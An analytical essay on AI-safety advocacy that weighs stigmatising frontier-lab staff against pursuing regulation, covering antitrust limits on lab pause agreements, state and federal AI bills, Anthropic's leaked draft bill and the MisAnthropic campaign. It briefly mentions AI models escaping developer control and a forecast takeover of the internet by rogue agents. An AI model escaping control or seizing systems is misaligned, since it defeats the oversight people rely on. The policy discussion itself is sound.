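Miller posted his conference speech on the discussion site LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). A reader, Kaj Sotala, had hoped for an attempt to find common ground with conservatives and objected that much of the speech demonised anyone associated with building AI. Miller answered that laws and treaties would not be enough, and that advocates had to stigmatise "anyone associated with building AGI/ASI". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

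Another critic of the labs objected to the word "associated" because it could cover an engineer who works on self-driving cars, or even somebody trying to stop AI. The critic wanted people responsible for frontier development to face serious social consequences, along with regulation and financial pressure, but thought advocates should above all help people understand the real risks, and that an indiscriminate campaign would make this harder. Miller called this reasonable and largely agreed. He said he objected to people trying to build what he called a "Sand God", not to narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

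The two disagreed less than their first comments suggested, but "responsible" still needs a definition. One possible test is whether the next frontier model would arrive noticeably later if people refused to do a given job. Someone who designs the main training run clearly meets this test. The company's cook doesn't, and neither does the security engineer who stops thieves from copying the model. Many product and sales staff fall in between, because the revenue they bring in pays for the next model.

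An advocate has at least five possible targets.

- **The activity.** A person can escape this kind of disapproval by changing jobs, which is what the advocate wants. The difficulty is defining capabilities work, since some safety techniques also make models more useful.
- **The companies.** The MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026 was aimed at one of them. Companies don't feel shame, but customers and recruits can choose a competitor, so this works best where the labs really differ.
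- **The leaders.** They decide what the company does, there are few of them, and they chose to be public figures. They also have the most admirers to make up for any contempt, and at least one has had a petrol bomb thrown at his home.
- **All employees.** This is the simplest message, and it condemns thousands of people who have little say over which models the company trains.
- **The safety staff.** Miller has called their work "safety-washing", and Ellen also worried that respected researchers lend a lab their good name. But most of the insiders who have publicly asked for a slower pace would probably be among the condemned.

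It matters that capabilities work is hard to define. In an older argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member complained of meeting capabilities researchers at movement events and having to treat their work as normal, when much of the movement thought it among the most harmful things a person could do. Another member, who defended being friendly to these researchers, argued that their jobs taught them skills they could later use for safety. Asked about it four years later, he said the complaint had been much closer to the truth than his own position, but he thought they both should first have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between capabilities and safety research.

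The member who complained also suggested something milder than ostracism. Safety advocates could give people who take a capabilities job "for now" the benefit of the doubt only if they make a specific commitment in advance. An engineer might promise to move to safety work within two years, or to resign if her lab drops a particular safeguard. Her friends would have a reason to think less of her only if she broke her word. This is much fairer than judging her by her employer's name, although she could easily forget a promise to friends once her shares have vested.

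Critics of the labs also disagree about whether to condemn people or their actions. When Miller urged advocates to call lab staff evil, one advocate replied with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Meir prayed for the death of some hooligans in his neighbourhood, and his wife Berurya told him to pray for an end to sins rather than sinners. On this view, an advocate may tell an engineer that her work is evil but shouldn't tell her that she is, because an accusation about her character leaves her nothing to change and makes conversation harder. Miller accepted that he was polarising things, and thought the time to do it was while advocates still had some influence.

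### How other campaigns turned out

| What people condemned | Who condemned it | Did law come first? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, 2018 | Scientists worldwide, including 122 in China who signed a statement | Partly. Many countries banned it, but China had only rules without a specific criminal penalty | He lost his job and went to prison, and no wave of imitators followed |
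| Human reproductive cloning | Scientists, churches and governments | No, but many countries passed bans within a few years of Dolly | Nobody has proved that they cloned a person |
| Biological weapons research | Scientists, governments and some soldiers | A 1925 treaty banned use, but not development | The United States stopped in 1969, while the Soviet Union carried on in secret |
| Tobacco | Doctors and health campaigners, later governments | No. Law and disapproval grew together | American adult smoking fell from 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022, and the companies stayed profitable |
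| Owning fossil fuel shares | Students, churches and universities | Some climate laws already existed | Many institutions sold their shares, and world fossil fuel use still reached a record in 2024 |

He Jiankui's case is the most encouraging for Miller, because disapproval came before legal action. When He announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, colleagues around the world condemned him within days. His university fired him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China then made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

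But scientists already disapproved of such experiments, and that hadn't stopped him. Several American researchers knew something about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none warned the public. The taboo may also be weakening. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million to work on embryo editing, with Sam Altman among its backers.

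Human cloning comes closer to a case of stigma working without law, since the United States never passed a federal ban on it, but there was also very little demand. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and few parents want a genetic copy of somebody badly enough to accept those odds. Low demand also helped with biological weapons. President Nixon's advisers doubted that the United States needed them when it had nuclear weapons, so it lost fairly little by giving them up. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned their development and then secretly built the largest programme in history. A treaty and near-universal disapproval did not stop a government that wanted the weapons and expected not to be caught.

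Tobacco is a better comparison for a product with hundreds of millions of willing customers. Smoking lost its glamour while governments taxed it, restricted advertising and banned it indoors, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of disapproval from the effect of these measures. Investors who ignored the stigma and held tobacco shares earned high returns.

Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, examined how campaigns to make institutions sell their shares affect companies. They expected the sales to do little, because other investors would buy the shares. They thought stigma was the larger threat, since it could frighten off suppliers, staff and customers and encourage politicians to act. Restrictive laws followed almost every earlier campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco and apartheid South Africa. This fits Miller's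 view that much of stigma's effect comes from making laws easier to pass, but doesn't prove it, because public anger could have produced both the campaigns and the laws.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected a wider set of examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) to answer the claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology. Her list includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and vaccines against a type of streptococcus, which American regulators barred from human trials for decades. She noted that countries have largely avoided human genetic modification without an explicit agreement, even though it might have made them more competitive. She also thought that broad condemnation of AI progress could influence many small decisions about jobs, lab policies and laws.

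The list shows that restraint is fairly common, even when people could have made money or saved lives. But in most of her examples, much of the restraint came from regulators.

Geoengineering is a cleaner test. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over Sweden to try out equipment for studying how particles might reflect sunlight away from Earth. The flight would have released nothing, and no law forbade it. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected, as did environmental groups. The researchers' advisory committee recommended a delay, the flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. This suggests that disapproval alone can stop people who care what others think. Meanwhile a tiny start-up, Make Sunsets, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking anyone, and in 2025 another company, Stardust, raised $60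 million to develop the technology.

Miller prefers examples from his own area of science. In the comments on *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, he wrote that political hostility had crushed intelligence research and behaviour genetics, although both had promised great benefits. Some researchers in those fields certainly suffered for their choice of subject. But a 2018 study of the genetics of educational attainment used DNA from 1.1 million people, so behaviour genetics evidently still attracts money and talent.

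Frontier AI has far more eager customers than cloning or germ warfare ever did, so a campaign to stigmatise all of it would probably make slow progress over decades and need a lot of help from the law, as the campaign against tobacco did. A campaign against only recursive self-improvement, in which AI agents design the next model, might do better. Ordinary users get a chatbot whether or not labs do this, so they have little reason to defend it. However, the labs want it very badly and can do it without outsiders seeing.

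### Side effects

Condemnation could change who works at the labs as well as how many people do. The most worried employees might resign first, leaving a less worried staff, an effect Yudkowsky described as evaporative cooling. Advocates can reduce this effect by focusing on students who haven't yet chosen a job and by praising insiders who speak up. But disapproval is hard to confine to students, because some of them have friends or relatives who already work at the labs.

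Stigma might also keep whistleblowers quiet. An employee who has seen something alarming needs to believe that people outside the lab will help her. Miller offers lab staff a path to redemption in which they go through months of shame and despair and can then make amends by exposing their former employers. An employee told to expect that is likely to stay at the lab, where her colleagues still like her. Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of working for the labs, and ten weeks later he was protesting alongside people who had always opposed them. He would probably not have joined them if campaigners had spent those three years calling him a traitor to his species.

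An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller wants to shame, joined the argument on LessWrong after it had turned to whether Adolf Eichmann was evil. He doubted that stigma would work, found the Nazi comparisons abhorrent, and said they didn't make him want to talk to the people making them. Another participant answered that if the danger is as great as many advocates believe, lab employees are helping to commit the worst atrocity in history, and should at least recognise their responsibility. Both reactions are understandable, but the researcher works on making AI safe and reads what the labs' critics write, and advocates would hurt their cause by losing many listeners like him.

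**Would the work just go elsewhere?** Disapproval of genetically modified crops was strong in Europe, where governments approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. American farmers kept planting them, and now use them on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land. Capabilities work could likewise continue abroad if engineers in San Francisco became ashamed of their jobs and those in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi did not. It could also move to less careful labs in the same city, which was Alexander's worry about shaming the more careful ones.

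He Jiankui's case counts against this worry to some extent. Chinese scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, although the government could have tried to take the lead in gene-edited children instead. Moral disapproval can cross borders if scientists on both sides share it. But no government was counting on edited babies for economic growth or military power.

A small movement that condemns its neighbours may end up isolated. One participant in the LessWrong argument called this a "moral duel". If you accuse someone of evil before most people agree with you, onlookers have to decide which of you is the bad person, and they may well choose you. Miller replied that most people are already worried about AI but don't realise they are in the majority. The polls support his claim that most people are worried, but people can think AI is moving too fast without thinking that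 those who build it are wicked.

Opponents can use stigma too, and some have a much larger audience. *Geoffrey Miller's quick takes* describes a campaign by President Trump, David Sacks and the Pentagon against effective altruism, the charitable movement from which many safety advocates come. Its motto was "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Miller wrote that thousands of influential people who had never heard of the movement were soon repeating that it was un-American. Others in the discussion thought he was exaggerating, and one judged from Wikipedia page views that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, had attracted far more interest. Miller replied that his fellow members underestimate how vulnerable they are to hostile public opinion. If he is right, they also have reason to be careful about starting a contest in public shaming.

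Moral condemnation can also encourage exaggeration. geoffreymiller told his conservative audience that the big AI companies want people to have their most intimate relationships with AI. Sotala objected that most of them did not, pointing out that Claude sometimes reminded users it was a chatbot and that OpenAI seemed surprised by how attached people had become to one of its models. After another reader brought up Mark Zuckerberg's plans for AI companions, Sotala accepted that the description might fit Meta as well as Musk's company. Naming only those two would have been more accurate, but a speaker who wants listeners to find the whole industry disgusting has a reason not to. Listeners who later notice the exaggeration may also stop believing the claim about extinction.

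Nobody can control how far disapproval goes once it has spread. Miller opposes violence and has written that the backlash should be strong enough to pause AI for a few decades, but not so strong that anyone gets hurt. A sympathetic reader doubted that anyone could control its strength that precisely, and thought the guilt for any violence would lie with whoever committed it. The reader may be right about guilt, but advocates can still choose a milder word than "traitor".

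### Is it fair?

Many people at the labs believe they are making a dangerous situation safer. Good intentions alone don't justify their work. A driver who speeds through a village to get a friend to hospital, for example, still risks the villagers' lives without their consent. But a lab employee's work is harder to judge, because nobody has measured whether it raises or lowers the risk. People who think it raises the risk can say that she is wrong, and even that she is taking an unacceptable risk with other people's lives, but they need much better evidence to say that she has a bad character.

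Wrongly condemning someone is also hard to undo. One critic of the labs, who has joined protests outside them, supports stigma against working there but refuses to call most of the staff evil. He pointed out that calling someone evil tells other people to distrust and exclude them, and that you can't just say "oops" afterwards if you were wrong.

The methods of stigma matter as well as its targets. Anybody may decline to congratulate a friend on a job at OpenAI, and a university may refuse a lab's sponsorship. Neither takes away anything that the friend or the lab had a right to. In the backlash that Miller forecast, landlords might refuse to rent to AI researchers and nurseries might turn away their children. That would punish people without a hearing, including some who have never trained a model.

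## Is regulation a better target than the companies themselves?

One reason to prefer law to stigma is that legislators have to define an offence before a government can punish a frontier lab for it, and the company gets a hearing. Stigma offers no such protection to, for example, an engineer whose landlord disapproves of her job. But most people who want to concentrate on governments do so because companies in a race can't hold back for long, whatever their leaders want.

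Some safety advocates argued in 2024 that regulation is a better target than the companies because competition for funding drives out cautious labs. Training a frontier model costs so much that only big technology companies and a few large investors can fund it, and they won't pay for a model that the lab might refuse to sell on principle. A lab that puts safety first therefore loses its funding to one that doesn't, and only labs that maximise profit stay at the frontier. The advocates' best example was the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back in charge within a week.

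These advocates concluded that boards, charters and safety frameworks would stop constraining labs as soon as they became expensive. They thought people who fear AI should treat a lab's policy staff as ordinary corporate lobbyists and take their own ideas to public officials. They made an exception for technical safety research, because labs also want models that follow instructions.

Later events support much of this. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it was promised. But the claim is too strong. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract by keeping two limits on military use, and OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Both decisions could be explained as investments in reputation, but a theory that explains every sacrifice that way can't be tested. The labs also don't all lobby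 alike. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that they disagreed about a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

It is more defensible to claim that a lab can act against its commercial interest, but only as far as its investors and rivals allow. Anthropic's November measures suggest that they currently allow a delay of weeks. Advocates can reasonably ask a lab to publish a risk report, but if they want a delay of years, they need somebody who can bind every lab at once.

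### Why the labs can't just agree to slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs gain 12 each if both slow down but only 10 each if both race, because racing causes expensive accidents. If only one races, it gains 15 and the other gains 4. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 10 instead of 12.

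A fine for racing changes a lab's choice. If the expected fine is more than 3, a lab that trusts its rival to slow down will slow down too. If it is more than 6, slowing down is better even when the rival races. The labs could set such a penalty by contract, without new legislation, but American law may forbid them to sign one.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge most agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. A joint pause by frontier labs looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

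Felstead applies this to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other labs stop work on similar models. They all resume work once the developer has investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what the labs have promised each other.

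| Version | What the labs commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to test, notify each other and pause | High, possibly illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
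| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that orders the pause | None |

The private pause agreements that would do the most for safety are also the most likely to fail under antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that an effective pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, all of which help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Safety may be no defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic AI risk, but he doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

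Advocates may have to target regulation anyway, because companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk antitrust suits. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs want triple damages, arguing that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

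The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust waiver. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and antitrust exemptions (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration more bluntly called the AI companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who are no allies of the administration, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

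The labs can still do a good deal together. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the waiver debate suggests, and Felstead thinks testing each other's models and sharing incident reports would probably survive a challenge. He suggests that Congress amend a 1993 law on joint research so that courts would judge a time-limited, reviewable safety pause under the rule of reason. The antitrust agencies could also publish guidance, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the four who sued in September.

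Even a lawful agreement would be hard to check, and the kind of pause Anthropic has endorsed depends on verification. An inspector can see that a data centre is using a lot of electricity without knowing whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers. Amodei wants embedded evaluators partly because they could see what the chips are doing. But every lab would need them, because a METR team at Anthropic can't tell Anthropic what Google is doing.

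### What the states have made compulsory

State legislators have already turned several voluntary practices into legal duties.

| Bill | Status | What large developers must do | Voluntary practice made compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut models down, hire outside auditors | None |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publishing a framework and model reports |
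| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Publishing a framework, telling officials about incidents |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties similar to SB 53's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Letting outsiders check compliance |

SB 1047 would have been the strictest on conduct. Its early versions also created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue a developer before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic objected. In a letter discussed in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, it asked legislators to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". This approach works for ordinary accidents, because a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it, but it works badly for an accident that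 would bankrupt the company many times over or leave nobody to sue it.

Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he didn't quite endorse it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it even after the changes. Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and asked a group of experts to advise him on a different approach.

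California's SB 53 mainly requires frontier AI companies to be open about their safety practices. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it would "formalize practices" that the company and many of its competitors already followed. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by complying with European or federal rules. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

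This is roughly what the advocates feared in 2024, when they warned that a law based on the labs' own frameworks would start from what the labs were willing to offer. SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model has to be, and a lab can still rewrite its framework. Unlike any voluntary commitment, though, the law makes it illegal in California to lie about a safety framework and allows fines for labs that break their own published rules.

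New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic said some of the bill's key definitions were too broad to comply with, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

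Illinois then went further than either state. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes SB 315 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California had rejected that requirement twice in two years, once by veto and once by amendment, so a measure that fails in one state can evidently still pass in another.

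### Congress and the money around it

Congress has passed nothing comparable. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

By December 2026 there were three main proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand of the labs:

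- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make labs get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

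The SAFE AI Act would make something like Anthropic's arrangement with METR compulsory for its competitors, with evaluators who answer to the government.

Companies and safety advocates are also spending money to influence who is elected to vote on such bills. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Donations that large might make some advocates reluctant to criticise Anthropic, though advocates still criticised it in October.

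### Anthropic's leaked bill

The strongest case for cooperating with a lab on legislation is that its staff understand the technology and can give busy congressional offices a workable draft. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it published a legislative framework alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal.

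The confidential draft that Politico obtained in October put this framework into legal language. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
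- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but the labs could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.
- An evaluator who found such an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it after finishing the assessment.
- The bill would override some state AI laws.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Hashim also worried that a weak law would use up Congress's interest in the subject and prevent a better one.

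Anthony Cimino, replying for Anthropic, said the draft left out some measures the company wants passed. He said preemption should be "scalpel-like", and that Anthropic wanted it to be clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but also to guard against abuse. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

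Mowshowitz objected that people take a bill a company circulates as what it is asking for, so a weak draft shows Congress what Anthropic would accept. He thought the government should take a frontier model down first and let the company argue afterwards. He noted that even workplace law comes closer to this than the draft did, because officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. The government would also probably have to rely on an evaluator chosen by the lab for its only inside information.

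Anthropic has a better reason than most companies to want a judge involved, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on 1 July. Mowshowitz agrees that this was a terrible way to restrict models, and wants a formal procedure that companies can quickly challenge.

The word "imminent" is harder to defend. In September, Amodei warned that a takeover of the internet by rogue agents was six to twelve months away and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage. A court applying his company's draft might have found the takeover too distant to count and the attack too small.

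Anthropic's public position has since become stronger. On 30 November, Amodei listed five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The leaked draft included nothing like the last two. Congressional offices had been reading that draft in private, so the public criticism that preceded Amodei's list was possible only because somebody leaked it. Advocates who help a lab write legislation should therefore ask the lab to publish the text, and should feel free to criticize it.

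### Objections to relying on governments

The most common objection to regulation is that large companies will capture the rules. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process that generic manufacturers can't afford. The state laws mostly avoid this by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A power to block models could still favour companies like Anthropic over those that release downloadable models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But the leaked draft points to a different kind of capture, in which a large company makes the rules too weak. Abandoning regulation wouldn't fix either problem, but reducing the incumbents' influence would help with both.

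Legislatures are also slow. Almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and SB 53 taking effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which means mid-2028 even if Congress approved it in January. Democrats take control of both chambers that month, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to act, though they may face a cool response from the White House. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If the shorter forecasts of danger are right, new federal law will probably arrive too late. Existing powers may be quick enough, since the Commerce Department got two models withdrawn in June without a new statute.

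Weak enforcement is easier to fix. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is unlikely to change Anthropic's behaviour, because the company took in that much roughly every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or about $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue for those nine months. As with voluntary promises, the chance of being caught matters as much as the penalty. Improving detection would cost more than raising fines, because it requires paying skilled inspectors.

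Foreign rivals are the hardest problem for regulation. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks democracies mustn't let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. Unlike Amodei, he wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If the talks fail, he wants it to resume as slowly as it safely can.

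Neither view supports targeting the labs instead. Anthropic can't sign a treaty with China or send inspectors to a Chinese data centre. Testing, incident reports and audits delay a lab by weeks at most, so a country can require them without giving up its lead. The rivalry matters much more for laws that would stop or greatly slow development.

### What lawmakers need from everyone else

Regulation is the better target for anyone who wants all the labs to accept a costly restraint, but advocates can't win it by lobbying alone. The legislators who wrote SB 53 could require safety frameworks because labs and outside researchers had spent two years working out what one should contain. Trahan joined Obernolte after Anthropic told the public what Mythos could do. Without people who test models and labs willing to publish uncomfortable results, legislators have little to put in a bill and little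 reason to write one.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and the veto probably did him little political harm. Voters are more worried now, and after the midterm elections politicians have some reason to fear them. But worried voters can't tell whether a bill's definition of "imminent" makes it useless, so they depend on people like Mowshowitz to read it for them.

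Governments will still need experts after a bill passes. Illinois has to find auditors who understand frontier models by 2028, and the SAFE AI Act would need government evaluators who can work alongside a lab's engineers and understand what they are doing. Most people with those skills work for the labs, which can pay them far more than a government can.

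## Should advocates treat the more cautious companies differently?

Lori Trahan began working on AI legislation after Anthropic told the public how well its Mythos model could hack. A company that volunteers such information helps legislators but also gives its critics much of their material. Advocates have to decide how harshly to treat such a lab.

Praising a cautious lab rewards its caution and may lead other labs to seek the same praise. It also helps the lab recruit, win customers and reassure officials that a responsible company is leading a race that many advocates want to stop. A lab that has made many promises is easy to criticize because there are more promises it could break. But if advocates criticize the lab with the most promises more than any other, its rivals may decide not to make any.

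### Broken promises or bad conduct?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Lab A promises 10 units of care and delivers 7, while Lab B promises nothing and delivers 2. A lab loses 1 for each unit of care it delivers and 1.5, in recruits and goodwill, for each unit of criticism it receives. Advocates could criticise each lab in proportion to how far it falls short of either its own promises or the 10 units they want from every lab.

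| | Cost of care | Criticism for broken promises | Total cost | Criticism for conduct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 7 | 3 | 11.5 | 3 | 11.5 |
| Lab B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 14 |

If critics count only broken promises, Lab A can cut its costs from 11.5 to 2 by becoming as careless and as silent as Lab B. If they judge conduct, the same change raises its costs to 14. Judging conduct discourages this change only if criticism costs the lab enough. If each unit of criticism costs 0.5, Lab A would save money by copying Lab B under either rule.

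Advocates can't entirely ignore broken promises, or labs would have no reason to keep them. They could judge labs by their conduct and add half a unit of criticism for each unit of promise broken, which brings Lab A's costs to 13.75, still just below Lab B's. Adding a full unit instead brings them to 16, and Lab A would again do better by copying Lab B. Even the smaller penalty gives Lab A a reason to withdraw its promise without changing its behavior, so advocates also need to give some credit for making promises.

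How dangerous a lab is also depends on how likely it is to build dangerous AI first. If Lab A has a 50% chance of building it first and a 20% chance of then mishandling it, Lab A contributes a 10% risk of disaster. If Lab B's figures are 5% and 60%, it contributes only 3%, so Lab A is more dangerous even though it is more careful.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded the standards group Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They may believe this without thinking Anthropic is the most careless company.

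### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit behind the 2023 warning about extinction from AI, launched its campaign against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using a safety brand to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves itself. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

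According to an introduction above the statement, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but Anthropic is singled out because only it presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed the statement by the evening of 19 November.

The signatories include Nate Soares, Max Tegmark and the leaders of PauseAI, who all want AI development to slow down or stop. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement under the name Beff Jezos and wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, also signed. So did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal.

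Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said in a statement quoted by Constantin that these people disagree about nearly everything, but all see a threat in a company that has convinced itself that its dominance serves the common good. That worry isn't confined to safety advocates. In June, the business analyst Ben Thompson had already argued in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government.

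In July, Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive that opposed restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI both signed. Some signatories probably think Anthropic is too cautious. People who build on open-weight models have good reason to resent its position, but many safety advocates share its caution.

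No single concession would please both groups, and the statement avoids this problem by making no specific demand. Cage-free egg campaigners told each company exactly what it had to do to end the campaign against it. Anthropic can't comply with a call for people to reject it, so the campaign gives it little reason to change any particular practice.

The statement may still be politically useful. Legislators who see Anthropic as the voice of the safety movement could assume that a bill acceptable to Anthropic goes as far as the movement wants. Adler told Nolan that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and a long list of signatures makes that more obvious.

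### Are the charges fair?

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which announced the campaign, argues that Anthropic's behaviour does not match its safety branding. For example, Constantin reports that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage.

The charge about self-improvement is mostly accurate, since Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next Claude. Whether the company "races" is less certain, because Amodei disclosed twelve days later that it had delayed its next big training run.

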